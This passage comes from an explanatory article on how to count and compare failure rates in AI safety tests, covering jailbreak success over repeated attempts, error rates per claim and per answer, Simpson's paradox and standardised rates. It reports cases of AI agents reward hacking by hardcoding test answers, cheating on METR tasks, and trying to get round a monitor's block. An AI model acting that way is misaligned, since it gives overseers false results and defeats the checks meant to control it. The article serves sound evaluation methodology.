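Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $N$. The share of items still without a failure shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many runs leave about 40% of the remaining items standing. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster rise in the any-of-N rate. (One remark late in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

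To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from the failure counts and start from the rate they observed at $n$ runs, $R_n$:

$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If a model has failed 70% of items within 100 runs and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or about 88%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate for 1,000 attempts, the Beta method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious formula was off by 12.04 points, and its predictions were never too high. In one case with GPT-4.1-mini, the real rate was 92.6%, while the Beta method predicted 89.4% and the obvious formula predicted 77.2%.

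Feng and colleagues also saw the success rates of two attack methods cross on one model, GPT-4.1-mini. One method was less successful than the other with a single attempt per request, but more successful with 15. Two real models could change places in the same way as A and B, because the arithmetic is the same, but this experiment doesn't show that any have.

The Beta assumption is a problem for models like B because it gives practically every item some chance of failing. The predicted rate therefore always approaches 100% eventually, however slowly, while B's true rate stays at 10%. A hundred clean runs aren't enough to distinguish an item that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand runs, so extrapolating far beyond the test requires assuming which kind of item the model has.

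Another problem with very large numbers of attempts is that most models' failure rates end up close to 100%. An evaluator can then report how many attempts it takes to reach a given rate. In three of Feng and colleagues' tests, attackers needed 484, 320 and 223 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests. The predictions from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197.

### One any-of-k figure is not enough

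Developers now publish any-of-k rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives results from a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside content try to redirect an agent. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks per scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

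An any-of-15 rate alone doesn't determine the per-attempt rate. Astra's 8.5% is consistent with a per-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6%, if every scenario had the same chance of failure, to 8.5%, if that share of scenarios failed every time and the rest never did. For Sol the range is 2.1% to 27%. The ranges overlap, so the any-of-15 rates can't establish which model fails less often on a single attempt. OpenAI's chart avoids this problem by also showing the rates for 1 and 10 attempts.

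The same card separately reports OpenAI's own prompt injection test, where the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged per query, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which is a failure rate of 0.21% for Astra. The 0.21% and 8.5% figures come from different tests and count different things, so neither is "the" prompt injection rate.

### Statements and answers

Testers choose how many runs to count, but the number of factual statements depends on the model's answers. Suppose models X and Y each give 100 answers. X makes 20 statements per answer, of which 2% are wrong, and Y makes 5, of which 4% are wrong. X then makes 40 errors in 2,000 statements, and Y makes 20 in 500.

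X has a lower error rate per statement than Y, but which model is better per answer depends on how the errors cluster. If no answer contains more than one error, 40% of X's answers and 20% of Y's contain one, so Y is better. If errors occur independently, the shares are 33% and 18%, and Y is still better. If each model's errors are concentrated in as few answers as possible, X has two answers with errors and Y has four, so X is better.

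Adding obvious truths to answers lowers the error rate per statement, and making fewer statements lowers the error rate per answer, so either rate can improve without the model becoming more accurate about anything.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both units for conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use. A grading model with web access listed the factual claims in each response and looked for errors. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers 75% of the time. The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has the figures:

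| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI compares each new model with the one it replaced, and the new model has a lower error rate both per claim and per response. The size of the improvement depends on the unit. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 26% fewer errors per claim but had 44% fewer responses with a major error.

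The two older models change places depending on the unit, with o3 slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim but slightly less accurate per response. This is probably partly because o3 made more claims, about 8.8 per response against 7.8, working back from the chart. But the per-claim rate includes minor errors, while the per-response rate counts only major ones, and the per-claim gap of 0.2 points is small enough to be chance. The published figures therefore show a reversal, but they don't clearly show that answer length caused it.

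OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% figure can be literally true only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right, so it may mean that wrong claims became 23% rarer. The test used conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that this should slightly favour any new model, since the old one is tested on cases where it was already known to fail.

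The definitions have shifted from one card to the next. The GPT-5.2 update counts responses with a major error, the GPT-5.5 Instant card counts responses with any factual error, and the Astra card describes a per-response rate but no per-claim rate. OpenAI noted in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that per-claim error rates are far lower than per-response rates because most responses contain many claims. A reader who compared a per-claim figure from one card with a per-response figure from another would see a large change in accuracy that might not exist.

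### Questions the model declines

A model can also shrink the denominator by not answering. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports rates for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions that add up to 100% of the questions. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, so it declined about 5%. The much smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano got 11% right and 31% wrong, so it declined about 58%.

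Nano gave wrong answers to 31% of all questions asked, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking. When it did answer, however, nano was wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for gpt-5-thinking. Nano therefore does less harm to someone who will look elsewhere when it declines to answer, but someone who has an answer from nano has more reason to doubt it than if it came from gpt-5-thinking.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its error rate per question has therefore risen, but that alone doesn't show that its answers are less reliable.

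### Steps and assignments

An agent works through an assignment in steps, such as a command, a click or a message. Suppose agent X breaks a rule on 2% of its steps and takes 20 steps per assignment, while agent Y breaks a rule on 4% of its steps but takes only five. If no assignment has more than one violation, X breaks a rule in 40 of every 100 assignments and Y in 20. Someone who cares whether each assignment gets done without a violation should therefore prefer Y, provided that Y also finishes the work.

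That condition matters because an agent that gives up early has few chances to do harm. The software around the model can also change the count, for example by letting the model send three commands in one step. Steps also depend on each other far more than runs do. An agent that has taken a forbidden shortcut may keep using it for the next 30 steps, which makes 31 bad steps in a run that AISI's cheating test would count once.

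Sometimes the wording leaves the unit unclear. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI describes a test of long conversations about mental health that checks whether *any* response breaks its policy, but defines the score as the share of messages that don't. The model scored 0.913 on self-harm. This means that 8.7% of conversations contained a violation if the unit is a conversation, but about 60% did if the unit is a message and each conversation has ten messages that break the policy independently of one another.

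OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking by having both continue real coding sessions from the same point and using a monitor to classify the final turn. This gives both models the same number of chances to commit a violation, so neither can improve its rate by taking more turns. The rate of violations at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both. However, each model starts from a situation that an earlier session created, so the test will miss a model that tends to get itself into situations where violations are likely.

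A rate can also apply only after something has gone wrong. In one test in the Astra card, each run begins just after a second model has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The 5% is a share of blocks, so if one assignment in 20 leads to a block, Sol would try to get round it in 0.25% of assignments. A model that triggers more blocks will make more of these attempts at the same rate per block.

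### A rule for choosing the unit

The unit should be one whose number the model can't raise or lower, and it should be as large as the thing someone relies on. Requests, assignments and the full set of attempts an attacker is allowed are all set from outside the model. The model itself determines how many statements it makes and how many steps it takes, so a rate per statement or per step needs the average number of statements or steps beside it.

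| Who relies on the claim | Unit | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A user who sends each request once | Run | Numbers of items and of runs per item |
| A defender whose attackers can retry | Item, with the any-of-k rate | Rates from 1 up to $k$; the judge's false alarms |
| A reader who acts on a whole answer | Answer with at least one serious error | Statements per answer; share of questions declined |
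| Someone who extracts single facts | Fact, from a list fixed before the test | Share of facts the model leaves out |
| The owner of an agent | Assignment | Steps per assignment; share of assignments completed |
| A team that reviews an agent's actions | Step | Steps per assignment |

The value of $k$ should come from the deployment, such as the number of attempts a provider allows before it suspends an account. If nobody knows that number, the evaluator can report the value of $k$ at which the order changes. For A and B, the evaluator would report that A fails on fewer items if attackers get up to five attempts per request, and B if they get six or more.

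The evaluator chooses the unit to count before choosing the task weights. They compute the any-of-k rate for each item, average the items within each task, and then combine the tasks. Every task needs the same $k$, because otherwise a task with more runs per item would look more dangerous just because it was tested more.

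## Finding out why the two averages disagree

A pooled rate and a task-averaged rate can rank two models differently for two reasons. Each model may really be better on some of the tasks, as with A and B, or the tester may have run the models on different mixes of tasks, so that one model's tasks were harder overall. If the models have different strengths, the evaluator has to choose the average that fits the claim. If the mixes were different, the pooled comparison is unfair and needs correcting. Both can happen at once, but the evaluator can tell them apart using the number of runs and failures on each task.

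### Different strengths on the same tests

Let $d_k$ be model A's failure rate on task $k$ minus model B's, so that a negative $d_k$ means A fails less often there. If both models make the same number of runs on each task, they share the weights $w_k = n_k/N$. The pooled difference is then the sum of $w_k d_k$, and the task-averaged difference is the sum of $d_k / K$. Subtracting one from the other gives

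$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k d_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(K w_k - 1\right) d_k$$

The quantity $K w_k$ is the size of a task relative to the average task. It is 1 for a task with an average number of runs and 2 for a task with twice as many. So the gap between the two comparisons is the mean, over tasks, of (number of tasks × weight − 1) × difference. For A and B:

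| Task | Difference, A − B (points) | 3 × weight − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −3 | +1.40 | −4.2 |
| Coding | +4 | −0.55 | −2.2 |
| Browser | +12 | −0.85 | −10.2 |
| **Mean** | **+4.3** | **0** | **−5.5** |

The pooled difference is −1.2 points and the task-averaged difference is +4.3, which are indeed 5.5 points apart.

Because the third column averages to zero, the mean of the products is a covariance. It equals the correlation between task size and difference, times the standard deviation of each. For A and B, the correlation is −0.91 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 6.1. The gap is big only when task sizes vary a lot, the difference between the models varies a lot from task to task, and the two are correlated. Yuan and colleagues give two conditions under which the averages agree, equal denominators or equal ratios, and each makes one of the standard deviations zero.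 The averages can also agree by chance, when the correlation is zero.

If A had failed 5 points more often on every task, the gap would still be −5.5, but the chat product in the last column would change from −4.2 to +2.8. The column therefore doesn't show how much each task is responsible for the gap. Leaving out one task at a time and recomputing both averages is a more reliable way to find the tasks behind a reversal. Without the browser task, A still leads on the pooled rate (2.4% to 4.3%) and B on the task-averaged rate (5.0% to 5.5%). The two averages also disagree without coding. Without chat, B leads on both, so the disagreement depends on chat, the only task on which A is better.

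Two averages that use shared weights can disagree only if each model is better on at least one task. Suppose A had the lower failure rate on every task, so that every $d_k$ was negative. Weights are never negative and they add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Every term $w_k d_k$ is then negative or zero, and at least one is negative, so the sum is negative. A model that is better on every task therefore has the lower average failure rate under any shared weights, and it also has the lower worst-task rate.

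If one model fails less often per run on every task, an evaluator doesn't need to decide how to weight the tasks to rank the models. The ranking may not hold for sets of k runs, though, because the same model can still have the higher any-of-k rate, the share of sets with at least one failure.

A test of coding agents may be a real case. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by gaming the test instead of doing the work. They gave each agent 154 programming problems along with a file of test cases, so an agent could write the expected answers into its program ("hardcoding"). Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the official tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. At least one was practically impossible to pass honestly.

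| Problems | Codex (GPT-5) hardcoded | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) hardcoded |
|---|---|---|
| 145 unambiguous | 1 (**0.7%**) | 3 (2.1%) |
| 9 ambiguous | 4 (44.4%) | 3 (**33.3%**) |
| Pooled rate | **3.2%** | 3.9% |
| Task-averaged rate | 22.6% | **17.7%** |

The counts and both averages can be calculated from the percentages Gabor and colleagues publish. Codex does better on the pooled rate, and Claude Code does better on the task-averaged rate. The identity gives a gap of −5.5 points, about the same as for A and B.

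The evidence that the agents differ in this way is very weak. One more hardcoded answer from Codex would tie the pooled rates, and one fewer on the ambiguous problems would give Codex the lower rate on both averages. The reversal also disappears under a broader definition of failure. Gabor and colleagues separately count "heuristic solutions", which handle many of the test cases without solving the general problem. Claude Code wrote many more of these. If they count as failures, Codex has the lower rate on both averages, at 4.5% against 24.7% pooled and 28.5% against 39.2% task-averaged.

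Still, a similar pattern appeared when a wider set of models ran in identical software. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking on the unambiguous problems, but on the ambiguous ones, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did.

### Different mixes of tasks

The proof above needs both models to have the same weights. In the pooled rate, each model's weights come from its own runs, so unequal run counts break the guarantee. Take two more invented models, C and D, with 1,000 runs each:

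| Task | Model C failures | Model D failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 200 (**1%**) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Hard | 80 of 800 (**10%**) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| **Pooled rate** | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 46 of 1,000 (**4.6%**) |
| **Task-averaged rate** | **5.5%** | 8.5% |

C fails less often than D on both easy and hard tasks, yet its pooled failure rate is nearly twice D's because 80% of C's runs were on hard tasks, compared with 20% of D's.

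This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that comes out the same way in every group reverses or disappears in the combined data. Karl Pearson and colleagues described it in 1899, and it is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

Definitions of Simpson's paradox differ. *Simpson's Paradox* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) lists the 27 ways a comparison can come out in two groups and in the merged data, since each of the three results can favour either side or be a tie. It counts only four as the paradox, those in which both groups favour one side and the merged data either favour the other or are tied. The reversal between A and B doesn't fit this definition, because the tasks don't all favour the same model. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) also applies the name to reversals like this one, so readers should check which definition a safety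 report uses.

The paradox can't occur if C's highest task rate is below D's lowest, because a model's pooled rate always lies between its lowest and highest task rates, whatever the mix of tasks. Here C's highest is 10% and D's lowest is 2%, so a reversal is possible.

The task-averaged rate avoids the problem between tasks because it gives both models the same task weights. But it still pools the runs within each task, so differences in how those runs were set up can cause the same problem. The LessWrong post *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes testing OpenAI's o3 on a single task, speeding up a training program. With the original instructions, o3 hacked in 10 of 10 runs. With an added instruction about the situation, it hacked in 3 of 10. If those were the true rates, a tester who used the original instructions in 90% of runs would report a 93% hacking rate for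 o3 on this task, while one who used them in 10% of runs would report 37%.

### Kidney stones

The classic medical example is a British study of kidney-stone treatments by Charig and colleagues, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1986. It compared open surgery with a keyhole procedure in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture. In terms of failures, the results were:

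| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 of 87 (**7%**) | 36 of 270 (13%) |
| Large | 71 of 263 (**27%**) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| **All** | 77 of 350 (22%) | 61 of 350 (**17%**) |

Open surgery failed less often than the keyhole procedure on both small and large stones, but more often overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with under a quarter of the keyhole patients. This difference in patients gave the keyhole procedure the lower overall failure rate, so a hospital that compared only the overall rates would have wrongly concluded that it was more effective.

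### Splitting the pooled difference into rates and mix

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference between two pooled rates into a part due to the groups' rates and a part due to the mix of groups. It starts from an identity for a single task. Write $w^C_k$ and $w^D_k$ for the shares of each model's runs on task $k$, $r^C_k$ and $r^D_k$ for their failure rates, and put a bar over a letter for the mean of the two models' values. Then

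$$w^C_k r^C_k - w^D_k r^D_k = \bar{w}_k\left(r^C_k - r^D_k\right) + \bar{r}_k\left(w^C_k - w^D_k\right)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, because the cross terms cancel. Adding this up over tasks gives

$$\text{pooled difference} = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{w}_k\left(r^C_k - r^D_k\right)}_{\text{rates}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{r}_k\left(w^C_k - w^D_k\right)}_{\text{mix}}$$

Easy and hard tasks each make up 50% of the runs when the shares for C and D are averaged. The rates part is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 2) + 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −3.0 points. The mean failure rates are 1.5% on easy tasks and 12.5% on hard ones, and C's share of runs is 60 points lower than D's on easy tasks and 60 points higher on hard ones. The mix part is therefore −0.6 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 12.5 = +6.6 points. The two parts add up to +3.6 points, the amount by which C's overall failure rate exceeds D's. Relative to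 D, C's behaviour lowers its overall failure rate by 3 points, but its harder test raises it by 6.6.

In the kidney-stone study, open surgery's overall failure rate is 4.6 points higher. The difference in rates contributes about −5.4 points and the difference in mix about +9.9, which don't add up to exactly 4.6 because of rounding.

The size of each part depends on the choice to use mean shares. The rates part would be −4.2 points with C's mix as the base and −1.8 points with D's. Kitagawa's version is the average of the two. All three values are negative because C is better on both tasks. If each model were better on a different task, the sign could also depend on the base, and the evaluator would need a reason to prefer one mix.

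The covariance identity and Kitagawa's split fit together. When the mixes differ, replace the shared weight in the identity with the mean share $\bar{w}_k$, and the gap between the pooled and task-averaged differences becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left(K\bar{w}_k - 1\right) d_k + \sum_k \bar{r}_k\left(w^C_k - w^D_k\right)$$

where $d_k$ is now C's rate minus D's. The left-hand sum is the effect of task sizes when models have different strengths, and the right-hand sum is the effect of unequal mixes. Here are both for the four comparisons so far, in percentage points:

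| Comparison | Pooled difference | Task-averaged difference | Gap | From task sizes | From unequal mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1.2 | +4.3 | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Codex − Claude Code | −0.6 | +4.9 | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| C − D | +3.6 | −3.0 | +6.6 | 0 | +6.6 |
| Open surgery − keyhole | +4.6 | −5.3 | +9.9 | 0.0 | +9.9 |

These are unusually clean cases. In a real evaluation with unequal run counts, both of the last two columns will usually be nonzero.

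### How the mixes become unequal

Few testers would deliberately give one model more hard tasks than another. But a plan with equal runs can easily produce unequal data.

**Dropped timeouts.** Suppose two models both fail 2% of easy tasks and 12% of hard ones, and each starts 500 runs of each kind. One model is slow and hits the time limit on 300 of its hard runs, which the tester discards. If the remaining runs fail at the usual rates, the slow model's pooled failure rate is 34 of 700, or 4.9%, while the other's is 7.0%, because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the slow model's counted runs.

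Correcting the mix would fix this example, but only because the remaining hard runs fail at the same rate as the dropped ones. If the model tends to break rules when it is running out of time, the dropped runs are the worst ones, and reweighting the remaining runs can't correct for their absence.

**Refusals and idle runs.** A tester may count only the runs in which the model engaged with the task. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 99 of the 178 judged runs of the model Kimi K2.5 produced no experiments. Kimi reward-hacked in 37 of the other 79, a rate of 46.8%. If none of the idle runs counted as a hack, the rate over all 178 would be 21%. Leaving out idle runs made little difference for most of the other models, so the choice affects Kimi's place in the ranking more than any other model's. It could also change how much each family of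 tasks counts toward the average, which matters because the hacking rate across all models ranged from 16.3% on one family to 82.5% on another.

**Retries.** Test software often restarts a run after a crash or a blocked request. If every attempt counts, the tasks that crash most get more weight in the average. If only the last attempt counts, the result depends on why the earlier ones stopped. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tested o3, OpenAI's systems sometimes flagged a prompt as a usage policy violation, and METR ran it again. METR notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that the flags may have been more common when o3 was hacking, in which case its figures for reward hacking are too low.

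**Extra runs where failures appear.** A tester who sees worrying failures on a task will naturally run it more. Suppose a model fails 1 of 100 runs on one task and 10 of 100 on another, so its pooled rate is 5.5%. The tester adds 400 runs on the second task, which fail at the same 10% rate. The pooled rate is now 51 of 600, or 8.5%, although the model hasn't changed. A rival that didn't get extra runs still has equal numbers of runs on the two tasks.

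**Discarded cheating.** METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but a failure rate would have the same problem. If one of the models has no runs left on a task, Kitagawa's method has no failure rate to use for that task, and the comparison can cover only the remaining tasks.

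### How far the mix can move a real rate

An unequal mix of tasks has a larger effect when failure rates differ more between tasks, and for AI agents they can differ greatly. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it reward-hacked in every run.

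With those two rates, o3's pooled rate is roughly 0.7% plus 29.3 points times RE-Bench's share of the runs. The table adds an invented model that is half as likely as o3 to hack on each set:

| RE-Bench share of runs | o3, pooled | Model half as likely to hack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 7.7% |

The invented model hacks half as often as o3 in every row. But if half of its runs were on RE-Bench and only 10% of o3's were, it would appear to hack about twice as often as o3 (7.7% against 3.6%).

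Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. The difference between that 80% and o3's 0.7% or 30% doesn't show a trend, because the figures come from different task sets. Rogero also finds conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more often, which differences in task difficulty could partly explain.

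The 43-fold difference may be partly due to how METR searched for hacks. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, where scores can't go above 1, an AI monitor flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two hacks, the monitor found two more, and the check of high scores found one the monitor missed. Each method misses some hacks, and METR thinks its totals may be well below the true numbers.

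METR also suggests that o3 might really hack more on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program there, the tasks may be harder, and the surrounding software was different. For a comparison between models, the most important thing is that the tester searches equally hard for hacks by every model on a given task. If testers start reading more closely only after they spot a hack, they will find more hacks in the model they caught first.

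### When dividing the runs misleads

Dividing the data whenever possible and trusting the parts is not the safest approach, even though the examples of C and D and the kidney stones might suggest it is. We can show this with the same numbers.

Suppose that C and D worked on the same 1,000 assignments, and that the two rows of their table now divide the runs into short and long at 50 steps. C had 200 short runs with 2 failures and 800 long runs with 80. D had 800 short runs with 16 failures and 200 long runs with 30. C still has the lower failure rate in each row. But C failed 82 times and D failed 46 times on the same assignments, so D is the safer agent and the pooled rate is the right one to use.

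C looks better within each row because it takes more than 50 steps on many assignments that D finishes in fewer. These assignments are easier than the ones that take D more than 50 steps, so they lower C's failure rate on long runs. Only the easiest assignments remain among C's short runs, which lowers its failure rate there too. Taking too many steps may well be one cause of C's failures, and grouping runs by length leaves it out of the comparison.

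The right answer is now the opposite of the earlier one even though the table is the same, so we could not have found it by calculating from the table alone. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, makes this point about Simpson's paradox. Dividing the data is right when the factor we divide by comes before the behaviour and affects both who gets which test and how often they fail. For example, a stone's size comes before the choice of surgery, and a task's difficulty comes before the run. Dividing can mislead when the behaviour produces the factor, as the agent's behaviour determines the length of its run.

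Pearl holds that the right answer may be in the merged data, the divided data or neither, depending on the situation. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reply that both can be right for different questions, and that at least one is right in every published example of the paradox. The run-length example supports their first point. Someone choosing an agent for those 1,000 assignments should compare 8.2% with 4.6%. Someone reviewing one of C's long runs who wants to know how likely it is to contain a failure should use 10%.

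The answer could easily be "neither" in AI testing. If C had been given harder assignments and also took more steps than necessary, the pooled rates would make it look less safe than it is, and the rates by length would make it look safer. The evaluator would have to compare failure rates among assignments of similar difficulty instead.

A related mistake is to split the runs by something that both the model and the task influence, which statisticians call a *collider*. For example, whether a run finishes within the time limit depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty. Among finished runs, a slow model is left mostly with easy tasks, even if it started with the same tasks as a faster model. Teng and Lin exclude colliders from their method, which splits data automatically to explain such reversals, and warn that splitting by one can create a new bias.

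Whether a solution passed the tests is another outcome that works poorly for dividing results into groups. In Gabor and colleagues' evaluation, at least two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions to unambiguous problems failed even the test cases the agent could see. Searching for hacking only among successful solutions would have missed them.

Task categories can depend on the agents' behaviour even when they seem to describe only the tasks. Of the nine ambiguous problems in that test, Gabor and colleagues identified seven with an AI classifier and added two while reviewing the agents' runs. Since they mainly reviewed runs that a detector had flagged, problems where agents hacked were more likely to be labelled ambiguous. This could slightly raise the hacking rate on ambiguous problems, and with only nine problems, even a slight increase matters. Defining "hard" tasks as those on which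 models did badly creates the same problem. The time a skilled person needs is a better measure of difficulty, because the tested models can't affect it.

### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator who has two averages that disagree, or a reader with access to the counts, can work through these steps:

1. **Count the runs.** For each model and task, write down the runs started, the runs counted and the failures. If some runs are missing, find out whether the model's behaviour decided which ones.
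2. **Check the dividing line.** If something the model did could have moved a run from one group to another, as with run length, don't divide by it. Go back to groups fixed before the runs began.
3. **Compare the mixes.** If each task has the same share of both models' runs, unequal mixes between tasks can't be the cause. Each model must then be better on at least one task, and leaving out tasks one at a time will show which of them the reversal depends on.
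4. **If the mixes differ, split the pooled difference.** When the rates part and the pooled difference have opposite signs, the mix has determined the pooled order. When they have the same sign, the mix has changed only the size of the lead.
5. **Look inside the tasks.** Compare the items, instructions and number of repeats each model had within a task, since an unequal mix there affects both averages.
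6. **Move a few failures.** If one or two more failures on a small task would remove the disagreement, as with Codex and Claude Code, collect more runs before explaining it.

If the averages disagree because the models have different strengths, the choice of average depends on the claim being made. If they disagree because the models were tested on different mixes of tasks, the evaluator should give both models the same task weights, which produces a standardised rate.

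## Reweighting test results to the mix of tasks in use

Someone who knows what share of a model's real use each task makes up can weight its test results by those shares to calculate its failure rate for that use, without running another test. If the same weights are used for every model in the comparison, the results are *standardised rates*. Researchers have used such rates to study deaths since 1841, because a country with many old people can have a high death rate even if its people are healthy for their age.

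Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, explain the method US government statisticians use, with two invented groups of 10,000 people:

| Age | Share of standard population | Older group, deaths per 1,000 | Younger group, deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 30% | **20** | 30 |
| 25–64 | 30% | **40** | 50 |
| 65 and over | 40% | **60** | 70 |
| **Crude rate** | | 50 | **40** |
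| **Standardised rate** | | **42** | 52 |

The crude rate is all deaths divided by all people, like the pooled rate in a safety test. The older group has the higher crude rate even though its death rate is lower at every age, another case of Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of age, Anderson and Rosenberg use *direct standardisation*, which multiplies the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a *standard population* and adds up the results. For the older group this gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 42.

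In a safety test, tasks take the place of age groups and the deployment mix takes the place of the standard population. If $u_k$ is the share of use that falls to task $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's failure rate there, then

$$\text{standardised rate} = u_1 r_1 + u_2 r_2 + \dots + u_K r_K$$

Suppose a company's requests are 60% chat, 30% coding and 10% browser jobs. Model A's standardised rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, and B's is 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.0%. B is safer for this company, but A is safer for one whose requests are nearly all chat:

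| Chat / coding / browser | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 8% / 2% | **2.1%** | 4.2% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% (the test's own mix) | **3.3%** | 4.5% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 5.6% | **5.0%** |
| One third each | 10.3% | **6.0%** |

The pooled and task-averaged rates appear in this table because they are standardised rates too, as long as both models ran the same items.

### Break-even weights

The order of A and B changes somewhere between 80% and 60% chat, and it's easy to work out where. Keep coding and browser jobs at 3 to 1, as they are in both of those mixes. A fails 3 points less often than B on chat. On everything else, B fails 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 points less often than A. If chat is a share $c$ of use, the two advantages cancel when

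$$3c = 6(1-c)$$

which gives $c = 2/3$. A is safer if chat makes up more than two-thirds of requests, and B is safer if it makes up less.

Evaluators should publish this break-even point next to the task rates. A buyer may not know whether chat makes up 71% or 78% of their requests, but they often know whether it is above two-thirds. Publishing the break-even point also makes it harder for a developer to present a mix that favors its own model as the natural one.

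A and B are equally safe when chat makes up 57% of requests and the rest are all coding, or when chat makes up 80% and the rest are all browser jobs. So A is safer in any mix with more than 80% chat, and B is safer in any mix with less than 57%. Between 57% and 80%, the answer depends on how many of the other requests are browser jobs.

It also depends on rates that the tester measured on a limited number of items. If each item is an independent sample and the model runs it once, the standard error of a standardised rate is

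$$\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2\,\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}}$$

As with equal weights, a task with few test items but a large weight makes the whole rate noisy. If we allow for sampling error in the rates of A and B, and assume that their failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the two-thirds break-even point runs from about 10% to 84% chat, because 50 browser items and 150 coding items are too few to estimate it precisely. An evaluator who finds an interval this wide should run more coding and browser items before telling a company with 60% chat to choose B.

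### Choosing the standard population

For more than fifty years, US health statisticians used the age distribution of 1940 as their standard. By the late 1990s it no longer resembled that of the country's population, and federal and state agencies were using at least three different standards. The government therefore switched to the projected population of 2000, starting with deaths in 1999. People 65 and over made up 6.8% of the old standard and 12.6% of the new one.

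Anderson and Rosenberg recalculated past death rates to show the effect of the change:

| Comparison | 1940 standard | 2000 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 in 1995 | 503.9 | 918.5 |
| Change in the death rate, 1979–95 | −12.7% | −9.2% |
| Change in the cancer death rate, 1979–95 | −0.7% | +3.8% |
| Black death rate divided by white death rate, 1995 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Black death rate minus white death rate, per 100,000, 1995 | 289 | 335 |

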